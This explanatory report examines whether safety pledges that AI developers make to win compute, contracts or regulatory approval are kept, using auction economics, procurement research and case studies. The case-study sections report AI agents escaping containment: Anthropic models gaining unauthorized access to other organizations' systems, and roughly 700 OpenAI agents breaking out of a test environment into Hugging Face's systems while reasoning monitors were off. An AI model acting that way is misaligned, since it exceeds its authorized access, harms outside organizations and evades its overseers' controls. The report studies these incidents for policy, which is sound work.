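# Are Safety Pledges Made to Win Compute or Contracts Honored? Evidence, Scoring, Verification and Enforcement

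## What a safety pledge buys, and why winners overpromise

A safety pledge is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) about what it will do to keep its models from causing harm. Developers make many of these promises to the public, and others to a particular party that has something they need: a government with a site for a data center, a ministry with a contract to fill, a regulator whose approval they are waiting for, or whoever controls a large stock of computing power. Computing power, or compute, means the chips, data centers and running time used to train and operate AI models. When several developers want the same compute, somebody has to choose between them, and a developer that offers more safety may win over one that offers less. An award is the decision to give a developer the compute, site, contract or approval it wants.

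A developer might pledge to set aside a share of its compute for safety research, or to let outside testers examine a model before release. It might pledge to pay for better security around a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Or it might promise to pause if a model turns out to be dangerous. Setting aside compute costs money from the first month, while a promise to pause costs nothing on the day of the award and may never cost anything, because the danger that would trigger it may not appear. Years may pass before anyone learns whether the bidder meant it.

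### Pledges, conditions and outcomes

A pledge is any stated promise about future conduct, enforceable or not. A condition is a pledge that the parties have written into the award, with a stated consequence for breaking it. For example, a developer makes a pledge when it tells a ministry it will spend 10% of its new compute on safety research. The pledge becomes a condition if the agreement says the ministry will withhold the next shipment of chips when the share drops below 10%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a proposal of this type, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for that notice before granting access.

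A pledge is a problem when it helps a developer win a bid but isn't written into the contract. Once the award is made, the developer already has the benefit of the pledge and may lose only some reputation by breaking it.

A pledge to spend 10% of the awarded compute on safety research during 2027, for example, can have five outcomes, plus a separate one for cases where nobody can tell which occurred.

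| Result | What happened to the 10% pledge |
|---|---|
| Kept | The firm spent 10% or more in 2027. |
| Kept late | The firm delivered the full amount, but only by mid-2028. |
| Partly kept | The firm spent 6%. |
| Rewritten before it fell due | In September 2027 the firm changed the target to 5%. |
| Broken | The year ended and the firm had done nothing of substance. |
| Cannot be judged | The firm published no figures, or nobody had settled what counts as safety research. |

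Rewritten pledges need their own row because a firm that is free to lower its targets can meet them all. Some rewrites are sensible, for example when a promised test turns out to be useless. The label applies whether or not the rewrite was sensible, so that readers don't mistake the new promise for the original.

A rating of "cannot be judged" means the evidence doesn't show whether the firm kept its pledge. How these pledges are counted can change a firm's score a lot. Suppose a firm made ten pledges, kept four, broke two, and left four that nobody can judge. It kept 67% of the pledges that can be judged, but is known to have kept only 40% of all the pledges it made. Both figures are correct, and a firm with something to hide will prefer the first.

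### Why compute gives leverage

Conditions are probably easier to attach to compute than to anything else an AI developer needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rated only compute high on every property it examined.

Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that draws a great deal of power. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A published algorithm can't be withheld this way, because anyone who has downloaded the paper can copy it. Compute is also quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while no comparable measure exists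 for a researcher's talent. A concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties, with a single company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Controls on compute have weaknesses. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, and that some specialized models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Developers can also evade controls, for example by smuggling chips or renting data centers in other countries, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Several of the full report's authors worked at OpenAI, a large buyer of compute, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

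A more basic limit for pledges is that detectability, excludability and quantifiability are properties of what the awarding body gives, and what it gets back may not have them. For example, a ministry can count every chip it hands over and still have no measure of the safety it received in exchange.

### Why the winning promise tends to fail

Most research on failed promises is about auctions, construction and public contracting, so applying it to compute relies on analogy. The analogy seems fair because the mechanisms are general, but the effects may differ in size.

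A winning bidder can overpromise without lying. Suppose five firms bid for a block of compute. Each would deliver 10% of it to safety research, but none knows this in advance, so each promises its best estimate: 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14%. The average promise is accurate at 10%, but the award goes to the highest. The winner promised 14% and delivers 10%, falling 4 percentage points short.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about it in 1971. Several companies bid for drilling rights on the same tract, each using its own experts' estimate of how much oil is there. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one tends to win and then find less oil than it expected. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson) tested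 this by auctioning jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In a later experiment that Thaler describes, managers of construction firms, who bid for a living, did no better than students, so experience in other settings may not help much.

An oil company that guesses too high loses its own money, so it has a reason to hold back. A developer that guesses too high on safety still gets the compute, and the body that believed its promise bears the shortfall. Awards are therefore closer to the optimizer's curse, a relative of the winner's curse in which the chooser is the one disappointed. Lukeprog's forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a calculation of its size when someone picks the highest-rated of several equally good options, using estimates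 that are noisy but right on average. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with thirty. The same calculation gives 1.16 for five. If honest bidders' errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, an awarding body that picks the highest of five promises should expect the result to fall about 3.5 points short.

More competition therefore widens the gap between promise and delivery. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, proved this for a general model of choosing among projects and then simulated the size of the effect. They took 461 road and rail proposals from Swedish transport planning, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors that averaged zero so that the estimates were unbiased, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. When the errors had a standard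 deviation of 30%, the chosen projects overran on cost by about 15% on average, and their predicted benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%.

High promises can still help the awarding body choose. In the five-firm example, the promises carried no information because all five firms would deliver the same amount. Suppose instead that the firms would deliver 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, and that the same five errors lead them to promise 9, 8, 15, 22 and 21%. The winner promises 22% and delivers 20%. The awarding body misses the best firm and gets 2 points less than it expected, but still gets much more than the 15% it would average by choosing at random. Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that, in general, choosing by forecast beats choosing at random as long as better projects tend to get better forecasts.

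Some overpromising is deliberate, though how much is disputed. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, argues that promoters of large infrastructure projects understate costs and overstate benefits on purpose to win scarce funds, so the projects that look best on paper are the worst in practice. The argument is partly statistical, since Flyvbjerg holds that honest errors should scatter around zero. Flyvbjerg also argues that professional forecasters should have learned from seventy years of overruns.

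The simulation above answers the first point, since selection alone pushes the average honest error away from zero. It also weakens the second, because a forecaster whose estimates are right on average across all proposals has no bias to unlearn. The remaining evidence is testimony. One British transport planner told interviewers that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to say so, because local politicians and private partners "know that high costs reduce the chances of national funding." Interviews like this show that deliberate overstatement happens, but not how much of the shortfall it explains. Eliasson and Fosgerau do not claim that it explains none.

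American procurement law calls one form of overpromising "buying-in." The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) defines it as offering a price below expected cost while planning to raise the price after the award or recover the loss on overpriced follow-on contracts. The regulation's *3.501-2 General* states that buying-in can lead to poor performance and requires officials to stop the contractor from recovering its losses that way. The safety equivalent would be a developer that plans to spend 10%, promises 20%, and expects to negotiate the figure down later. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) reviews auction theory in which a few bidders who can abandon their offers with little penalty are enough to make the others bid more aggressively. By the same logic, an honest developer that would have promised 10% has to promise more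 or lose.

A firm can also sincerely pledge 14% and still deliver 10%. Once it holds the compute, every hour of chip time that goes to safety research is an hour it can't use for a product. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem for private contractors, with prisons as the main case. The contractor puts effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves it $c(e)$ and lowers quality by $b(e)$, and the contract is too vague to forbid the cuts. If each unit of effort costs one dollar, the contractor keeps cutting until the last unit saves one dollar, $c'(e) = 1$. The public would want it to stop sooner, at $c'(e) - b'(e) = 1$, because the public bears the loss of quality. An AI developer might similarly use fewer testers and easier tests without breaking a promise to "test before release."

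In the model, a private contractor also has a stronger incentive than a state employee to find improvements, since it can bargain for a share of the gain. But the bidder who plans to skimp most on precautions can offer the lowest price, as Decarolis notes, so an award that weighs price alongside safety may favor that bidder.

Winners can also bargain after the award, when the awarding body has one firm to deal with instead of five. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, studied Latin American contracts under which private firms ran roads, water systems and other public services. A firm would win with an offer that could not cover its costs, and then ask for better terms. The government often gave in, because refusing might mean that the firm walked away and ministers had to admit failure. Firms that foresee this bid accordingly, so the winner may be the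 best negotiator but a mediocre operator. In one water concession, the top offer to the government was several times the next best. Officials had the right to reject it as unrealistic but did not, for fear of looking corrupt. The winner asked to renegotiate shortly afterwards, and the concession eventually collapsed. Guasch found that governments renegotiated about 8% of the concessions they had awarded without competition, against more than 41% of all concessions outside telecommunications. This fits the idea that competitive bidding draws offers that bidders do not expect to honor. Guasch also gives another possible explanation, that firms that negotiated alone had already secured favorable terms at the start.

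Engel, Fischer and Galetovic observe that winners of road contracts routinely get better terms after they have built, although contract theory would predict that the party that has sunk its money into the road is the vulnerable one. A body that awards compute could in principle be in a stronger position than the governments Guasch studied, because it can reassign chips it still controls, while a half-built toll road is hard to pass to someone else. It loses that advantage if it has sold the chips outright, approved a data center that has since been built, or come to rely on the winner's models to run public services.

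All of these problems get worse when nobody can check the promise. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, how the developer splits it between training models and running them, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. Techniques for looking inside a model are not yet good enough to prove to an outsider how the model works, so a pledge like "our model will be safe" can't be checked. Even the plain 10% pledge is harder to check than it looks. Power meters and network monitors attached to the chips can record how hard they are working and how they communicate, but can't show what they are computing. A developer that promised 14% could report 14% by counting ordinary product work as safety research, and an inspector with a perfect log of chip time couldn't disprove it. The awarding body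 might notice the relabeling and still be unable to enforce the pledge. In the model of Hart and colleagues, both parties can observe the drop in quality, but neither can prove it to an outsider, so no enforceable contract can depend on it.

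## Deals that traded safety promises for compute, contracts or approval

In real deals, developers have mostly promised procedures, such as following security standards, admitting government testers, or giving a committee the power to stop a release. These promises are harder to measure than a pledge to spend 10% of new compute on safety research. In one deal, the developer made no specific public promise, and the owner of the chips announced a safety condition on social media. Five cases are close enough to the subject to examine in detail.

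### Federal land for data centers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), set up a competition for federal land. The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three sites where a company could build a data center large enough to train leading models. Winners would get a site and quick permits, but no chips, and they would pay for construction, power lines, environmental reviews and the market value of the land. The aim was to have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

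Officials had to consider sixteen criteria when choosing winners. One was the "safety and security measures" an applicant proposed for the site and its ability to carry them out. Another was whether its management structures would ensure sound governance. Others included financing, wages, water use and electricity prices. The order gave no weights, so a bidder with a weak safety plan and excellent financing could have won. Two criteria were an applicant's record of building similar projects and its record of complying with permits. No criterion specifically covered whether it had kept earlier safety promises, although officials could have considered this under a catch-all at the end of the list.

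The lease would have turned some of these proposals into conditions. Winners had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the protection of model weights. They also had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to cooperate on evaluating the models they developed or ran at the site. This gave an outside body a way to examine the models, which many safety pledges lack. But the required lease terms did not oblige a developer to act on the findings, so it could have kept training a model that did badly in a test without breaking those terms.

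The order gave the Defense Department a year to write regulations with "appropriate penalties." Those regulations concerned protecting computing hardware, so they might not have covered a developer that obstructed an evaluation.

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Neither department seems to have chosen a winner by then, although the deadline had been June 30. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the Energy Department named its first four sites on July 24. The firm expected the department to invite proposals in the following months and perhaps select developers by the end of the year. Pillsbury's account does not cover the Defense Department's sites, but Trump's order makes no arrangements for existing winners, which would be a strange omission if there had been any.

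The safety terms therefore never bound anyone. The new order still offered federal land, but a project could now qualify by committing $500 million in capital spending or adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. It did not require anyone to protect model weights or admit evaluators.

The winner's curse and the other mechanisms described earlier concern bidders who fail to deliver. In this case, the government dropped its own demand after six months, before any bidder could fail to meet it. Terms in a signed lease would probably have lasted longer than terms in an executive order, though Pillsbury warns developers that political transitions may test even contracts and permits.

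### SpaceX's condition on Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The owner was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI. In a post on X quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), Musk then wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, asking how they made sure that their Claude models were good for humanity, and had come away impressed. He said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps, but could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity."

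This looks like a safety condition with a clawback (a right to take back what the winner has received). But Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release omitted the condition. Roytburg could not establish whether the contract contained it. Musk's posts also named no test, report or safeguard that Anthropic had to provide, so outsiders have no specific promise to check. Willison assumed that Musk personally would decide what counts as harming humanity.

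Safety probably did not determine who got the chips. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal had more to do with SpaceX's upcoming stock offering, which would look better with a large AI customer. Grok, Musk's own AI assistant, was not using all of the capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, adds that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips while trying to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX therefore had strong reasons to rent to almost any customer that could pay.

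The length of the lease matters because it limits how quickly SpaceX can act on a breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that, according to SpaceX's May 20 stock-market filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day right to cancel. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treated this as a contradiction of the three-year deal.

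The two descriptions are mostly compatible. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the companies' filings. Under SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk's figure was probably the shortest possible lease and the filing's the longest. Six months would cost no more than $7.5 billion, compared with nearly $45 billion for three years. Musk's stated reason for wanting a short lease was also commercial: SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight."

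The contract is not public. When staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, asked about filing it, SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business and that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences." If SpaceX can leave for any reason, a separate right to leave over harm only lets it leave sooner. That could matter a great deal, since 90 days is a long time to keep supplying a model that is causing damage.

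Later amendments made it harder for SpaceX to take back the chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 describes spending of up to $120.5 billion on terms running into 2029. Neither side can give 90 days' notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Unless the unpublished contracts contain an exception for harm, SpaceX cannot reclaim the first block of chips until about April 2027, or the second until about the end of May.

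Reclaiming the compute would also be expensive for SpaceX, which now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's share. That is plausible while chips remain scarce, so the loss might be brief. Even so, with this much income at stake, SpaceX has a reason to interpret "harm humanity" narrowly.

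One incident has already shown how vague the condition is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, mentions that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after someone accidentally left the models in an environment without proper containment. Most people would probably say that this falls well short of harming humanity, but nobody has published a definition, so nobody outside the two companies can say what would count. The October terms were more than twice as large as those in May.

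### Chip exports tied to security promises

Governments can also ask for promises before they allow exports of advanced chips. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, backed by security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

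Promises like these mostly concern who can access the chips and the technology that runs on them, and cover little of what a developer might do to make a model behave safely. They should be easier to track than a research pledge, since chips are easy to count. But the announcements described requirements and reported no inspection results, so they don't show whether either buyer kept its word.

A government that licenses chip exports in batches can refuse the next batch after a breach. That penalty matters only while the buyer wants more chips, and it doesn't recover the ones already installed abroad.

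### OpenAI's memorandum with California

The fullest public record of such a deal comes from OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee nonprofits in their states, could object. In October 2025, both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) states that "safety will be prioritized" as a result.

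The signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), relies mainly on rules about who holds power. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee made up of nonprofit directors can order safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

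The attorney general's office is responsible for checking compliance. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission and give 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. The state may hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the changes that require this notice. The memorandum does not provide funding for independent inspections of safety work.

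The memorandum sends disputes to a San Francisco court but sets no fine for a breach and does not provide for undoing the restructuring. A court could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Most of these terms are therefore stronger than a pledge but weaker than a condition. The state also gave up its strongest leverage, the threat to object, when it signed.

Critics reviewed the results in a one-year assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*, and Not For Private Gain published its own review in September 2026. The best evidence from OpenAI's side is court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The terms with the clearest evidence, or the clearest lack of it, are these:

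| Term in the memorandum | Evidence after about a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One more director, besides Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline | Kept |
| The safety committee can delay or halt releases | Kolter testified that it formally requested delays twice and met no pushback | The committee has used the power; details are not public |
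| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The public cannot see their deliberations | Cannot be judged |
| The corporation gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to oversight | Disputed |
| OpenAI continues "to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" | The term sets no minimum | Almost impossible to break |

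The director pledge was the easiest to judge because it had a number and a deadline, and it was also easy to keep. The *OpenAI Report Card* concedes that OpenAI met the requirement but says it missed the intent, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also still sit on the corporation's board. That is a fair criticism of the memorandum but not evidence of a breach, because the attorney general asked for one more director and got one.

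The harder dispute concerns an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part, according to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

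Not For Private Gain considers the mission-only rule the most important concession in the memorandum, and argues that the attack raises doubts about whether OpenAI follows it. The doubts are reasonable, but the attack does not prove that OpenAI broke the rule. The rule is one of the hardest promises in the memorandum to check because it governs what directors may consider, and a board could think only of humanity and still make a terrible decision. Proving a breach would take minutes, messages or testimony showing that money influenced the choice. Nobody outside OpenAI even knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier escapes.

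The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the memorandum supports when it criticizes OpenAI on the basis that the nonprofit must properly staff its safety committee. The memorandum doesn't mention staff for the committee. It requires the corporation to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between the two. If the board never asks for oversight staff, the corporation has no request to refuse, and most of the board's members also run the corporation.

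The *OpenAI Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Shorter wording elsewhere may show that OpenAI's priorities have shifted, but it breaks this promise only if the certificate changed too.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply whether or not a company has signed a memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and refused to give details of all the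 incidents it knew about. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if they are true, a year of promised meetings did not give the state the information it needed about that year's most serious safety failure.

### Military contracts, where the buyer resisted limits

In the Pentagon disputes, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case."

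The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A developer may need that ability to enforce safety terms on a customer after a sale. The law is not settled. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

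OpenAI took a Pentagon contract and said the terms banned domestic mass surveillance and required humans to be responsible for the use of force. Outsiders have little chance of checking such terms because so much military work is secret. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the contract. The committee is arguably the natural internal check, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets the "safety and security" decisions under the committee's authority.

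A safety pledge helps a bidder only if the awarding body wants safety. Anthropic's demand for limits damaged its position with the military, so a developer that cares mainly about the next military contract might learn to ask for less. The government refused Anthropic's safety terms and removed others when it revoked the executive order, so better scoring of bidders would not have helped in either case.

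### Where the five cases stand

| Case | What the developer stood to gain | Safety terms | Who could check | Stated cost of a breach | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 | Federal land and quick permits | Security standards; agreement on model evaluations | US AI Safety Institute and the leasing departments | Left to later regulations | Revoked, apparently before any award |
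| SpaceX and Anthropic | Colossus 1, later more chips | No specific public promise; Musk's condition about harm | SpaceX | Loss of the compute, if the contract allows it | Deal enlarged; condition cannot be judged |
| Chip exports to the Gulf | Advanced chips | Security and reporting requirements | US government | Possible refusal of further licenses | Exports authorized; delivery on the promises cannot be judged |
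| OpenAI and California | Consent to restructuring | Safety committee powers, mission-only rule, extra director | Attorney general | None stated; disputes go to court | Director pledge kept; oversight disputed; state suing under other laws |
| Pentagon contracts | Military business | Limits on surveillance and weapons, which the developers sought | Mainly the parties themselves | Not public | Anthropic in litigation; OpenAI's terms cannot be judged |

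Five cases are far too few to estimate how often developers keep promises of this kind, and not all five are useful for that purpose. One probably never had a winner, and in the Pentagon disputes the developers were asking for limits on the customer. Only one promise in the table has a public text, a fixed deadline and a documented result. OpenAI kept it by appointing one director. A developer that kept only one promise in ten would have a 10% chance of producing that record, so it is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI would keep a more demanding promise. An awarding body that wants a starting estimate needs data from fields with hundreds of completed awards.

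## How often winning bidders deliver what they bid

Nobody has compiled delivery rates for AI pledges on that scale, so an awarding body has to use rates from construction, public services and subsidy programs. Each field defines success differently. A railway project counts as a success if it meets its budget, a water company if it keeps to its original contract, and a subsidized factory if it hires as many people as it promised.

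### Megaprojects

Construction has the longest record. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. It compares each project's final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate officials had when they decided to build. Only 14% cost no more than the estimate. The average overrun was 28%, with rail at 45%, bridges and tunnels at 34% and roads at 20%.

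The main weakness of these figures here is that they are cost estimates, not bids. Promoters do compete for public money, though, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this competition might explain why roads overran least. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while big rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a public vote. But the reason may instead be that tunnels are harder to build than roads.

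A cost figure also doesn't show whether the project was useful. Flyvbjerg documents that large projects tend to fall short on benefits too. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database that Mind Tools (2023) puts at more than 16,000 projects. According to Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), just under half of projects met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met both and also delivered the promised benefits.

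The 0.5% counts only projects that met every target, so a hospital that treats every patient it promised to treat but opens a month late counts as a failure. The other 99.5% may therefore include projects that delivered all their promised benefits. A promise with several parts can easily fail this test even when each part is likely to be kept. If a developer makes five safety pledges and has an independent 80% chance of keeping each one, its chance of keeping all five is only 33%.

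The share of projects that met budget also depends heavily on which projects are in the database. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) lists results for about 11,700 projects by type. Nearly half are IT projects, and 59% of those met their budgets. Excluding them lowers the overall share from 48% to about 39%. The share is 61% for solar farms and 3% for nuclear power plants.

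Most IT projects met their budgets, but the average overrun was 73% because those that went over budget often did so by a wide margin. An awarding body that knows only how often bidders keep their promises could therefore be unprepared for how far they fall short when they break them.

Bidding to host the Olympic Games is the closest comparison to a competitive award, since cities have usually submitted bids to a single committee. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found usable figures for 23 Games since 1968, and every one cost more than its bid. After adjusting for inflation, the average overrun was 159% and the median was 118%. Beijing in 2008 and Pyeongchang in 2018 each exceeded their bids by only 2%, though official accounts probably understate what hosts spend. The sample is small, and the figure for Paris in 2024 is partly an estimate.

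Budzier and Flyvbjerg think the terms of the award may partly cause the overruns. The host has to guarantee that it will pay for any overrun, and it can't move the opening date or drop events, so when something goes wrong it can only spend more. An AI developer with a fixed launch date and a fixed block of chips might similarly have only its safety work left to adjust.

### Deception, optimism or a changed plan

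Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that lying best explains the overruns, but they relied largely on the statistical argument that Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation weakens. The planning scholar Martin Wachs gathered better evidence by interviewing people who worked on American transit projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician.

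Wachs had a small sample and called most of the evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also accept that they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause, although they state flatly in their abstract that error cannot explain the pattern.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who worked at Australian universities, attacked this research in a paper with "fake news" in its title, TransportXtra reported. They think the choice between error and lying is a false one that ignores how governments buy large projects.

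Much of the dispute is about the baseline, the estimate that researchers compare with the final cost. The Suez Canal cost about 20 times its earliest estimate, but only three times the estimate from the year before construction began. Critics of the 2002 study's method object that estimates made at the decision to build are early, and that projects often change afterwards. For example, the builders of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, added safer crossings, fences and better sidewalks. In the critics' view, this made the line a different and safer project, so it is unfair to compare its cost with the original estimate.

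Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reply that officials could rely only on the estimate they had when they decided. They add that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs at first, because a project is more likely to win approval without them. The two sides have not settled the dispute. In a later reply, *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier warn against mixing baselines and removing outliers. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui answer in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that flawed methods produced much of the evidence for the planning fallacy, the idea that people plan as if everything will go well.

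An awarding body can use both baselines. To predict what it will get, it should measure from the promise that won the award, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues do. To judge whether the winner broke that promise, it should first adjust the promise for any changes the awarding body requested. If a ministry tells a developer halfway through to test for cyberattack skills instead of racial bias, the developer does not breach its promise by skipping the bias tests.

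The cause of a shortfall matters more for preventing it than for predicting it. Penalties might deter a bidder from lying, but they do little to correct honest optimism and nothing to stop a buyer from repeatedly changing the plan.

### Concessions

A firm that has won a concession, such as the right to run a water system, can try to renegotiate promises it regrets, so the share of contracts that nobody renegotiated roughly measures how often winners deliver what they bid. In Guasch's dataset of more than 1,000 Latin American concessions from 1985 to 2000, governments and firms renegotiated 30%, counting only significant changes that the contract had not provided for. The figure was 46% for competitively bid concessions outside telecommunications.

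They did so early. The contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but the average renegotiation came 2.2 years after the award, and 85% came within four years. The firm alone asked for 61% of them, the government alone for 26%, and both together for the rest. The results mostly favored the firm:

| Term | Renegotiations that changed it in the firm's favor | Renegotiations that changed it against the firm |
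|---|---|---|
| Timing of required investment | 69% (delayed) | 18% (brought forward) |
| Prices charged to users | 62% (raised) | 19% (lowered) |
| Yearly fee paid to the government | 31% | 17% |

The investment row is the most useful for AI because a promise to invest in pipes resembles a promise to spend compute on safety. In both cases, the firm pays and much of the benefit goes to other people. Firms got their investment obligations reduced in 62% of renegotiated contracts.

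The main weakness of this evidence is that renegotiating a contract does not always mean breaking a promise. For example, sharp devaluations in Mexico in 1994 and Brazil in 1999 hurt firms that earned pesos or reais but owed dollars. Firms could also have failed to fulfill contracts that were never renegotiated. Renegotiation rates vary widely across later samples. Global Infrastructure Hub found that 33% of projects had been renegotiated, after 3.6 years on average, and suspected that the true rate was higher because many contracts still had years to run. Slides by Benitez put the Latin American rate at 68%, after an average of one year.

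Guasch also found that 74% of water concessions were renegotiated, but only 10% of electricity concessions. Guasch attributes this to governments usually being able to find another power company, which makes a company's threat to walk away less effective. The renegotiation rate was 17% where a regulatory body existed and 61% where none did. It was 18% where the contract set performance targets and 70% where it required particular investments. These comparisons don't isolate causes, since water concessions might also be the ones with weak regulators and long lists of required investments.

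### Rural broadband

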